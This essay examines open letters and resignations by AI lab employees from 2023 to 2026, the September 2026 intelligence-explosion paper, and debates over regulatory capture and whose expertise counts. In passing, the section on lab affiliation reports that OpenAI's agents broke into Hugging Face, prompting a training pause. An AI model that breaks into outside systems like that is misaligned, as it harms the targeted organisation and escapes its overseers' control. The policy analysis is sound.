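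In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board and regulators, and to allow open criticism that protects trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, but only the employees could say first-hand what their contracts forbade.

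The October 2025 statement had the widest range of signers. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety newsletter reported more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the text didn't explain how a ban would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

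| Appeal | Who signed | What signers asked for | Companies' position | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Professors, technology figures, the public | A six-month pause | No frontier developer paused | Imposed no pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Professors and heads of labs | Priority for the risk, no specific action | Three heads signed | Acknowledged possible catastrophic harm at the Bletchley summit |
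| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees | Freedom to criticise employers | The demands were aimed at them | California protected some whistleblowers in 2025 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, religious and political figures, the public | A conditional ban | No frontier developer endorsed it | Imposed no ban |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of frontier companies | Tools for slowing development later | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Opened a US–China dialogue on AI, without limits on development |

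The last column lists what happened after each appeal, but the appeal didn't necessarily cause it. The British government, for example, had its own reasons for hosting a summit.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow that progress.

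The only credential the appeal's organisers accepted was proof of employment at a frontier company, so a professor without a company job couldn't sign. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, signed as Meta's vice president of AI research.

A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. The table combines these figures with an estimate by the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures he counted from each company that evening by the company's staff count on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

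| Employer | Signers at launch | Share of all signers | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The total passed 1,200 the next day. About 96% of the staff in Trask's estimate had not signed by the first evening, but that isn't evidence of opposition, since many of them may have agreed with the request or never seen it. Mowshowitz notes that senior people signed at a much higher rate. Senior signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz also found Musk's company conspicuously absent.

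Working at an AI company doesn't prove expertise. The list of signatories includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer alongside people who train the largest models. The signatures are evidence of what people inside the companies worry about, but a recruiter probably knows no more than a well-informed outsider about how soon AI will automate research.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the appeal. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The article also says that a campaign once led by AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres was increasingly led by the labs' own co-founders and chief scientists. The change was less sudden than this implies, because the heads of three labs had signed the extinction statement in 2023.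 The new elements were the number of ordinary employees involved, the official backing of two companies and a request that a government could act on.

Some coverage made the request sound stronger than it was. Hadas Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Washenko's (2026) headline, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, also overstated the request. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to have the option later.

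### Did affiliation make the difference?

It is unclear whether people listened in 2026 because the signers worked at labs, since three other things changed at the same time. The request was milder than in 2023 and 2025, OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and two companies had given their support.

The milder request probably accounts for much of the list's length and seniority. Mowshowitz notes that the organisers separated preparing to slow down from slowing down now, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and didn't spell out the worst outcomes. An employee who thought a slowdown premature could therefore sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that this vagueness let readers take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while signers could privately mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that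 the ambiguity was deliberate, but thinks it was the right choice.

Dean Ball's case fits this explanation. He had criticised the 2025 statement for its lack of detail, but in 2026 he signed an appeal to develop the missing methods. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. By then he worked for OpenAI, so it's unclear how much the request influenced him and how much his employer did.

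The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, made loss of control a news story a week before the appeal. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The breach can't explain everything, because Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause. It probably did more to draw press attention, and perhaps OpenAI's endorsement, than to win support among Anthropic's staff.

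The share of staff who signed the appeal was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, lower at OpenAI, which endorsed it, and lowest at Google, which did not immediately respond to CNN. Employees may have felt freer to sign when their bosses agreed, or Anthropic may hire more people who worry about AI, but three companies are too few to tell. Anonymous signers made up 24% of the list in 2026, compared with 46% of the much smaller Right to Warn group, whose demands their employers had not endorsed.

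Support from lab leaders also makes each signature less informative, because some engineers, like the followers in Goldman's example, may have signed whatever their leaders signed.

Affiliation did make the signers more credible on one subject, what AI companies expect, and that part of the appeal was news even to readers who doubted the forecast. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among staff of rival companies was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to". Politicians also rely on affiliation. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced plans for a bill in September, he argued that "the very people building this technology" had admitted the danger.

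Other people assessed the signers' claims rather than relying on who the signers were. Fist, Khan and colleagues reported on their assessment of the appeal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but less certainty about how much that would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They still recommended preparations, such as better technology for verifying agreements between parties who don't trust each other. The employees seem to have led these researchers to consider the subject, but not to have settled the answer for them.

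Nobody seems to have compared how much coverage each appeal received. Without that comparison, the best-supported conclusion is that lab affiliation helped the 2026 appeal get attention and made its claim about the companies' expectations more believable. How much the affiliation added beyond the breach and the cautious wording is unknown.

### What governments did next

The most forceful official action came before the appeal. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had already spent two months restricting advanced models. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models. The officials were reacting to what particular models could do.

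Congressman Ted Lieu tied the appeal to his proposed "kill switch" bill, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development. The administration had argued that international rules would hold back the United States in its competition with China, so the signers were asking it for international cooperation it distrusted.

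By September the risk of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. But on 25 September Ashley Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The accord he signed with company heads days later was voluntary. Neither the dialogue nor the accord created the means of slowing AI development that the employees had asked for, although the dialogue could be a place to start.

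The companies moved somewhat further. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to let independent evaluators examine their models. Company leaders can grant that kind of request without Congress, so the employees may have had more influence on their employers than on the government they were addressing.

### What former employees risk

Current employees can warn and keep their jobs, but people who leave in order to warn may lose some of their equity, the part of their pay that comes as shares or rights to shares. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's property, in stages. Someone who leaves loses whatever hasn't vested and may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale before selling the rest.

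Companies can also ask people to sign confidentiality agreements, which protect information, and non-disparagement agreements, which can bar them from criticising the company even when they reveal no secrets. The Right to Warn signers objected to both. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about were legal.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, when departing staff risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign a promise not to criticise the company. He refused to sign, expecting to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. The loss he expected when he refused is relevant to judging his sincerity, whatever he eventually kept.

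When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he was 75, had a university affiliation and had been famous for decades, so leaving probably posed little risk to his career. He said that he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted responsibly. Leaving removed a conflict of interest but gave him no new evidence, and his authority still rested mostly on his research.

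Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing more to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still held equity in OpenAI. Nobody has published the value of the Anthropic equity he gave up.

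Coxon was one of hundreds of Anthropic employees on the July list, and his name attracted no particular notice. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He had the same employer and much the same knowledge both times, so lab affiliation alone can't explain the difference. What he gave up by leaving may have made him more believable, but he also used much more frightening language in the post, and one person's resignation makes a simpler story than a list of names.

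Reporters sometimes overstated Coxon's inside experience. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes his alarm to three years "at the lab", although he had spent most of them at OpenAI. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His worry about what competition would lead it to do was a prediction, not a report of misconduct.

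### How quickly inside knowledge ages

Fist and colleagues put the doubling time for AI's abilities in software development at seven months. If that rate held throughout, a person who left a lab *t* months ago last saw systems that were weaker than today's by a factor of

$$2^{t/7}$$

| Former employee | Left | Spoke to legislators | Months between | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI | February 2024 | September 2024 | 7 | 2 |
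| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | May 2023 | September 2026 | 40 | About 50 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | October 2026 | 30 | About 20 |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | October 2026 | 1 | 1.1 |

The factors are only illustrations, since twice the ability at one kind of task doesn't mean twice the danger. They also exaggerate the disadvantage, because Hinton and Kokotajlo can use every model that companies have released since they left. They don't have access to unreleased models. Friends at labs can tell them about those, but a committee then hears the information second-hand.

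Someone who watched managers weigh a safety concern against a launch date has learned something about the company that may remain true through several generations of models. Knowledge of the models themselves goes out of date sooner, so a former employee is a better witness on how a lab makes decisions than on what its newest system can do, particularly more than a year after leaving.

### Costly signal or advertisement?

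People who find these warnings credible first point out that employees who speak out may lose their income, shares, friends and chance of another job in the industry, and may be sued. Few would risk that for a claim they believed to be false. The second argument is that employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* applies the first argument to Coxon and contrasts him with earlier critics who, it suggests, waited until their money was safe.

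Coxon also wrote in his resignation post, which Dalmacija Danas published in Croatian in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, that executives and leading researchers choose careful words in public but express fear in private. If so, their public warnings understate their concern rather than exaggerate it as advertising. However, outsiders have only his account of those private conversations.

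A personal sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right. Lab staff can share a mistaken assumption, and some accepted it before they were hired. Most signers risk little when their employer endorses the warning, so the argument from personal sacrifice supports Coxon and the Right to Warn signers much better than it supports the 1,134 signers of the July 2026 warning.

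Sceptics argue that warnings from lab staff can benefit their employers. Saying that a product could end humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. An Associated Press report published by Fortune noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Warnings also make a company look responsible, which may help it to recruit. Safety rules could favour established companies too. A $20 million audit is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but unaffordable for a start-up with $10 million, and rules against releasing powerful models openly could remove cheap competitors. On this view, established companies are asking the government to protect their lead in the name of caution.

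Sceptics also point to what the companies keep doing. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that competition prevents them from stopping, and Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two labs scores its outcomes as follows, with its own choice in the rows.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
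|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 1, although both would score 3 if they slowed down together. A lab in this position can sincerely want a binding rule and still refuse to stop alone. But the argument depends on the scores. Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after the Hugging Face breach, so a lab can bear at least a short delay. If racing risks a catastrophe that would destroy the racer too, the score of 4 for racing while the rival slows down is also too high, and stopping alone might be the better choice.

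The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. A US-only rule wouldn't address that concern. The international effort the employees asked for could address it, but only if each country could check what the other was doing.

The advertising theory also doesn't easily explain Meta. Meta's chief scientist signed the appeal on the day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". If alarm were simply good for business, Zuckerberg would have had reason to join in. His company has also promoted openly released models, so his opposition could be as self-interested as his rivals' support. A limit on the most advanced models would slow the leaders first and could help others catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a lead unless it also stopped those others from passing them.

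Both readings can be true, since an engineer may be honestly frightened and work for a company that profits from the fear. The Next Web describes the complaint about protecting established companies as "a charge, not a proven motive", and motives are hard to prove from statements that require no sacrifice. A company's position on detailed legislation should reveal more, because a company that supports rules that would cost it more than they cost its competitors is harder to accuse of marketing.

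### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, university professors and senior company scientists issued a joint warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper.

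They note that only thousands of people now work on advancing the most capable AI. Once AI reaches expert level in this work, they argue, one developer could run enough copies in parallel to have the equivalent of millions of top researchers working on its successor. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, the research centre where Chan works, describes preliminary evidence that the feedback from each generation to the next could overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns. Years of progress might then take months or less.

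Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that Chan and colleagues consider AI self-improvement far from certain. Shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate or slow training runs could prevent it. But they warn that if it began, governments might have too little time to react.

The paper's requests are much more specific than those in the July appeal, which asked only for tools to be developed. Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and require reports on how much research AI is doing. They also propose safety requirements for continuing development, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, a way to shut down dangerous experiments and emergency plans for a loss of control. Pachocki and Clark had signed the July appeal. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that this time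 they wrote in a personal capacity, so their names didn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to the proposals.

The listed affiliations make the authors' careers look more academic than they are. Only three of the 22 authors list a frontier developer: Pachocki, Clark and the economist Anton Korinek, who lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Song appears only under Berkeley, although she had signed in July under her Meta title. A reader relying on the list would miss her company job and the conflict of interest it creates.

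Agreement among these people still carries more weight than agreement among 22 colleagues. Pachocki and Clark work for fierce competitors. That same month, Bengio told the UN Security Council that companies had chosen the race they complained about, and then put his name beside those of two of their leading figures. The authors may influence one another, but they don't share an employer or a single financial interest. Academic opinion isn't united, however. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*, citing The Guardian, reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part.

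Even with professors on the list, the paper still depends on company evidence. Its figures for automation inside the labs include some from Anthropic, which says the share of research work that AI does with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. Clark may be able to check those numbers, but Hinton can't. The proposals for auditors and compulsory reporting would let a government check them too.

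## Who loses standing when lab affiliation counts for more?

People who study AI's effects on society often have even less access to the companies' data than Geoffrey Hinton does. Some of them argue that when access to a lab confers authority, people without it lose influence, and the questions they would have asked get less attention.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a version of this argument in "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They noted that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They considered the field's technical agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

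Who loses standing depends largely on who counts as an expert. People who study policing or employment know things about how a police force or an employer uses a model that the model's engineers don't. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue more generally that how researchers draw an academic field's boundaries affects whom others treat as experts and include in political debate.

Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 drew more specific complaints. CNBC (2023) reported that he had dined with dozens of House members the night before and one senator asked whether he would be qualified to administer rules for the industry. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said some of the praise sounded like "celebrity worship". Safiya Noble, a professor at UCLA who studies racism in search engines, objected that the people who made the problems were now in charge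 of solving them.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objected to a belief that she saw behind the deference. In remarks on the AI Now Institute's website, she said that executives such as Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, fuelled the perception that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp. She called this "a convenient narrative" that takes accountability away from elected officials and gives it to the industry that benefits. (Whittaker co-founded the institute, so her agreement with West counts for less than a second independent opinion.)

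The belief is convenient for companies, but also partly true. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) reported that only a few members of Congress had any technical expertise. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Quebec institute Mila, accepts that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some new risks, but warns that public accountability suffers if companies become the only judges of what regulators need to know. Legislators regulate medicines they couldn't make, but they have government scientists to advise them.

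### Claims that outsiders can't check

Some claims about AI can be tested by anyone. Yann LeCun ran AI research at Meta and had won a Turing Award, but once chatbots could answer his question about pushing a table, a teenager with an internet connection could show that his 2022 claim about text-only models was wrong.

Outside critics can ask what Anthropic means when it claims that AI does 26% of its research work with only "light supervision", but they can't look at the work. Suppose an economist tells a committee that this figure exaggerates how close the company is to automating research, and an Anthropic employee replies, "You have not seen what we have seen." The reply is true, and the employee may well be right. But the employee could say the same to every outside critic, including those who are correct, so the reply doesn't help the committee decide whether the economist is wrong.

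Evidence from inside a company can mislead people even if nobody lies. Suppose that a new safeguard does nothing, that the company tries 20 independent tests of it, and that each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one test looks favourable is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If a company runs 20 tests and publishes only the favourable one, outsiders who can use the model may repeat that test and fail to get the same result. Critics without access don't know about the other 19.

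Once a model is released, people outside the company can check some of these claims, though often after the decision that depended on them. Claims about the company itself, such as how well it guards its systems, may stay private indefinitely.

Many objections also have nothing to do with access to unreleased models. According to another page from the AI Now Institute, West wanted Altman's proposals to include limits on police use of AI and on biometric data such as face scans. A senator could not learn from an unreleased model whether police should scan faces at a protest. If a company can end that discussion too by saying "you have not seen what we have seen," it has gained authority on a subject where it has no special knowledge.

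### Regulatory capture

Critics fear that this deference will lead to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to see issues the way the industry does. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more strictly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a regulator who agrees with OpenAI isn't captured if OpenAI is right about what serves the public interest.

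Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before any government covered in the study was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. They were more concerned about weak rules than about rules that would shut out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. The channel of influence mentioned most often was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. Companies withholding information or releasing it selectively came up in nine, and the status of company figures in seven.

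One interviewee, from a technical research organisation, said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as "old" and promoted "the builders", who supposedly understood AI too well to be afraid of it. By July 2026 more than a thousand builders and their colleagues had signed a warning, so the same credential now supports the opposite message. A former congressional staffer said that debating companies on technical details was like arguing with the military about its own statistics, and "it feels like you're just losing".

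The study's sample is one-sided because Wei and colleagues approached nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They also showed interviewees a table of ways industry can exert influence before asking which mattered, and this probably prompted some of the answers.

Two 2026 studies looked for capture in documents. One of them, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, which would be hard because the results varied with both the source of the articles and the person labelling them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Two readers labelled each article separately, chose exactly the same mechanisms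 for 21 of the 100, and settled the rest by discussion. One common mechanism was disregard for existing laws, such as copyright law, which may be wrongdoing but isn't capture under the stricter definition unless it changes policy.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. American agencies invite written comments on proposed rules, and companies could in principle overwhelm the agencies with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every source businesses cited, comparing comments of equal length.

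| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Not a statistically significant difference from business.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But companies also lobby, and industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. The table's business group also includes many companies that have never trained a model, so the table is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

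Businesses may also cite less because they have less need to. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on their own authority instead of outside sources. A professor who comments on the risks of a new model has to point to published research, whereas its developer can describe the model directly. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints, compared with 39% for universities.

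Friendly treatment doesn't guarantee companies the laws they want, either. Lawmakers were again largely deferential when Altman testified in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But Axios warned in *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) that executives' policy proposals might not advance, because Congress has a history of stalling on technology. If the public interest requires regulation, a stalled Congress may be as bad as a captured one, but the companies' influence wouldn't necessarily be the cause of the delay.

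### Who has been left out?

Complaints show that people feel excluded, which is different from showing that they are. The evidence varies a lot between groups.

Some figures support bias researchers' complaints. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 media articles about AI in which no civil society voice was among the 25 most quoted people or organisations. Such a ranking favours companies, because reporters repeatedly quote the same few, while campaigners belong to many small groups. Margaret Mitchell, who studies bias and other harms, worried in May 2023 that Congress had started with the industry when it could have asked companies last. Sixteen months later she testified to the same subcommittee. Noble also complained that research money was going to computer science departments that work with industry, even when social scientists' findings had justified the funding. She may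 be right, but CNBC's report gives no grant figures.

Labour representatives had few seats at the Insight Forums, a series of meetings with AI experts that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began in 2023. Of the 22 people reported to be attending the first, 13 were heads of technology companies, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*, leaving nine places for researchers, labour leaders and user advocates. Unions can bargain without being regarded as AI experts. Whittaker saw more hope outside the federal government, in the Hollywood writers' strike, whose demands included protection from AI.

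Researchers who study surveillance seem to have more trouble getting their topic discussed than getting invited. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that attention to text and image generation allows people to ignore military, police and surveillance uses. When those uses come up, the researcher said, companies reply that the problem has nothing to do with them.

Social scientists had reason to feel overlooked when Britain set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. According to a post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, the Taskforce planned to rely on the knowledge of technical experts, whom it was hiring "at start-up speed". A team that tests models needs engineers, so the objection is really that Britain spent so much on testing and so little on anything else. Lawyers look better off, because trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual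 businesses did, so the industry evidently values legal expertise when it addresses regulators.

The evidence that academics outside the richest universities lose standing is indirect. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that universities lack the computing power to study large models, and poorer universities presumably lack it most. Nobody seems to have measured whether their staff testify or get quoted less as a result. Press attention was already concentrated on a few famous professors before ChatGPT existed, so access to labs can't be the only cause of the imbalance.

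The argument that people lose standing when lab affiliation counts for more is weakest for well-known sceptics of rapid progress. Gary Marcus testified beside Altman in May 2023, and LeCun addressed the UN Security Council. A lesser-known sceptic might have a harder time being heard, but so might an equally unknown researcher who expected rapid progress.

Community groups may have the strongest claim to standing. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society calls them "a notable omission" from much work on AI safety, although they may have significant knowledge. A tenants' association whose members have dealt with a landlord's screening software for years is in much the same position as the Cumbrian sheep farmers who dealt with radioactive fallout.

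### What defenders of the labs reply

Defenders can point out that universities narrowed the debate too, since academics who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked ridicule. Company staff made the subject easier to discuss, and when hundreds of them signed a warning, legislators could talk about loss of control without seeming eccentric. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had already written about the risk without working for a frontier developer.

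Present-day harms have also kept a place in official policy. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute that favours the sociotechnical approach, objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that her speech still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI". Others want a narrower definition. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who thinks that grouping biased image generators with threats to civilisation is a "purposeful confusion of terms". He has a point that the two problems may need different experts. But if governments fund only work called safety, work on bias will go unfunded if the definition excludes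 it.

Some critics without access have also turned out to be right. After the May 2023 hearing, Meredith Broussard of New York University told CNBC that technology companies say they are ready for regulation and then lobby for the opposite. In September 2024 David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, told senators that lobbyists were trying to block or weaken bills while chief executives called for regulation, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. Wei and colleagues likewise reported that many companies supported regulation much less in private than in public. Broussard based her prediction on how Facebook had behaved for years, so she didn't need to see an unreleased model.

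### How academics have adapted

Some academics get access to data and computing power by writing joint papers with company staff, and the company gets a university's name on the paper. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that this dependence favours research that is useful to whoever owns the computers. Birhane and colleagues describe closer ties, including sponsored doctorates, joint grants and dual affiliations.

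These arrangements can distort a field without changing anyone's mind. The former congressional staffer noted that companies can support people who already agree with them. Suppose that 30 of 100 professors think voluntary safety rules are enough, and a company gives grants to 20 of the 30. All 20 are sincere, but if the grants triple the grantees' output, the 30 go from writing 30% of the papers on the subject to 50%.

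Critics of the industry have such ties as well. The AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small circle of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had. This was only one conversation, but it suggests that past company money doesn't reliably silence people.

Outside evaluation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to allow, gives researchers access without joint authorship. A company can't tell an evaluator who has examined its model that they haven't seen the evidence. But evaluators depend on the companies, as government testing institutes already do. Auditors may also adopt the industry's outlook; one interviewee noted that they attend and speak at the same events as company staff. A right to publish without the company's approval would help. Chan and colleagues propose that governments place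 auditors inside the companies, which would make the auditors less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

Other academics stay outside and criticise. They need no company money, but they usually give up access, and they can come to depend on their reputation as critics instead. A professor who becomes known for saying AI is overrated will get invitations to say it again, and will find it embarrassing to change their mind when a new model does what they said was impossible. Reporters who want a balancing quotation make this worse, because they need the professor to be sceptical whatever the latest evidence shows.
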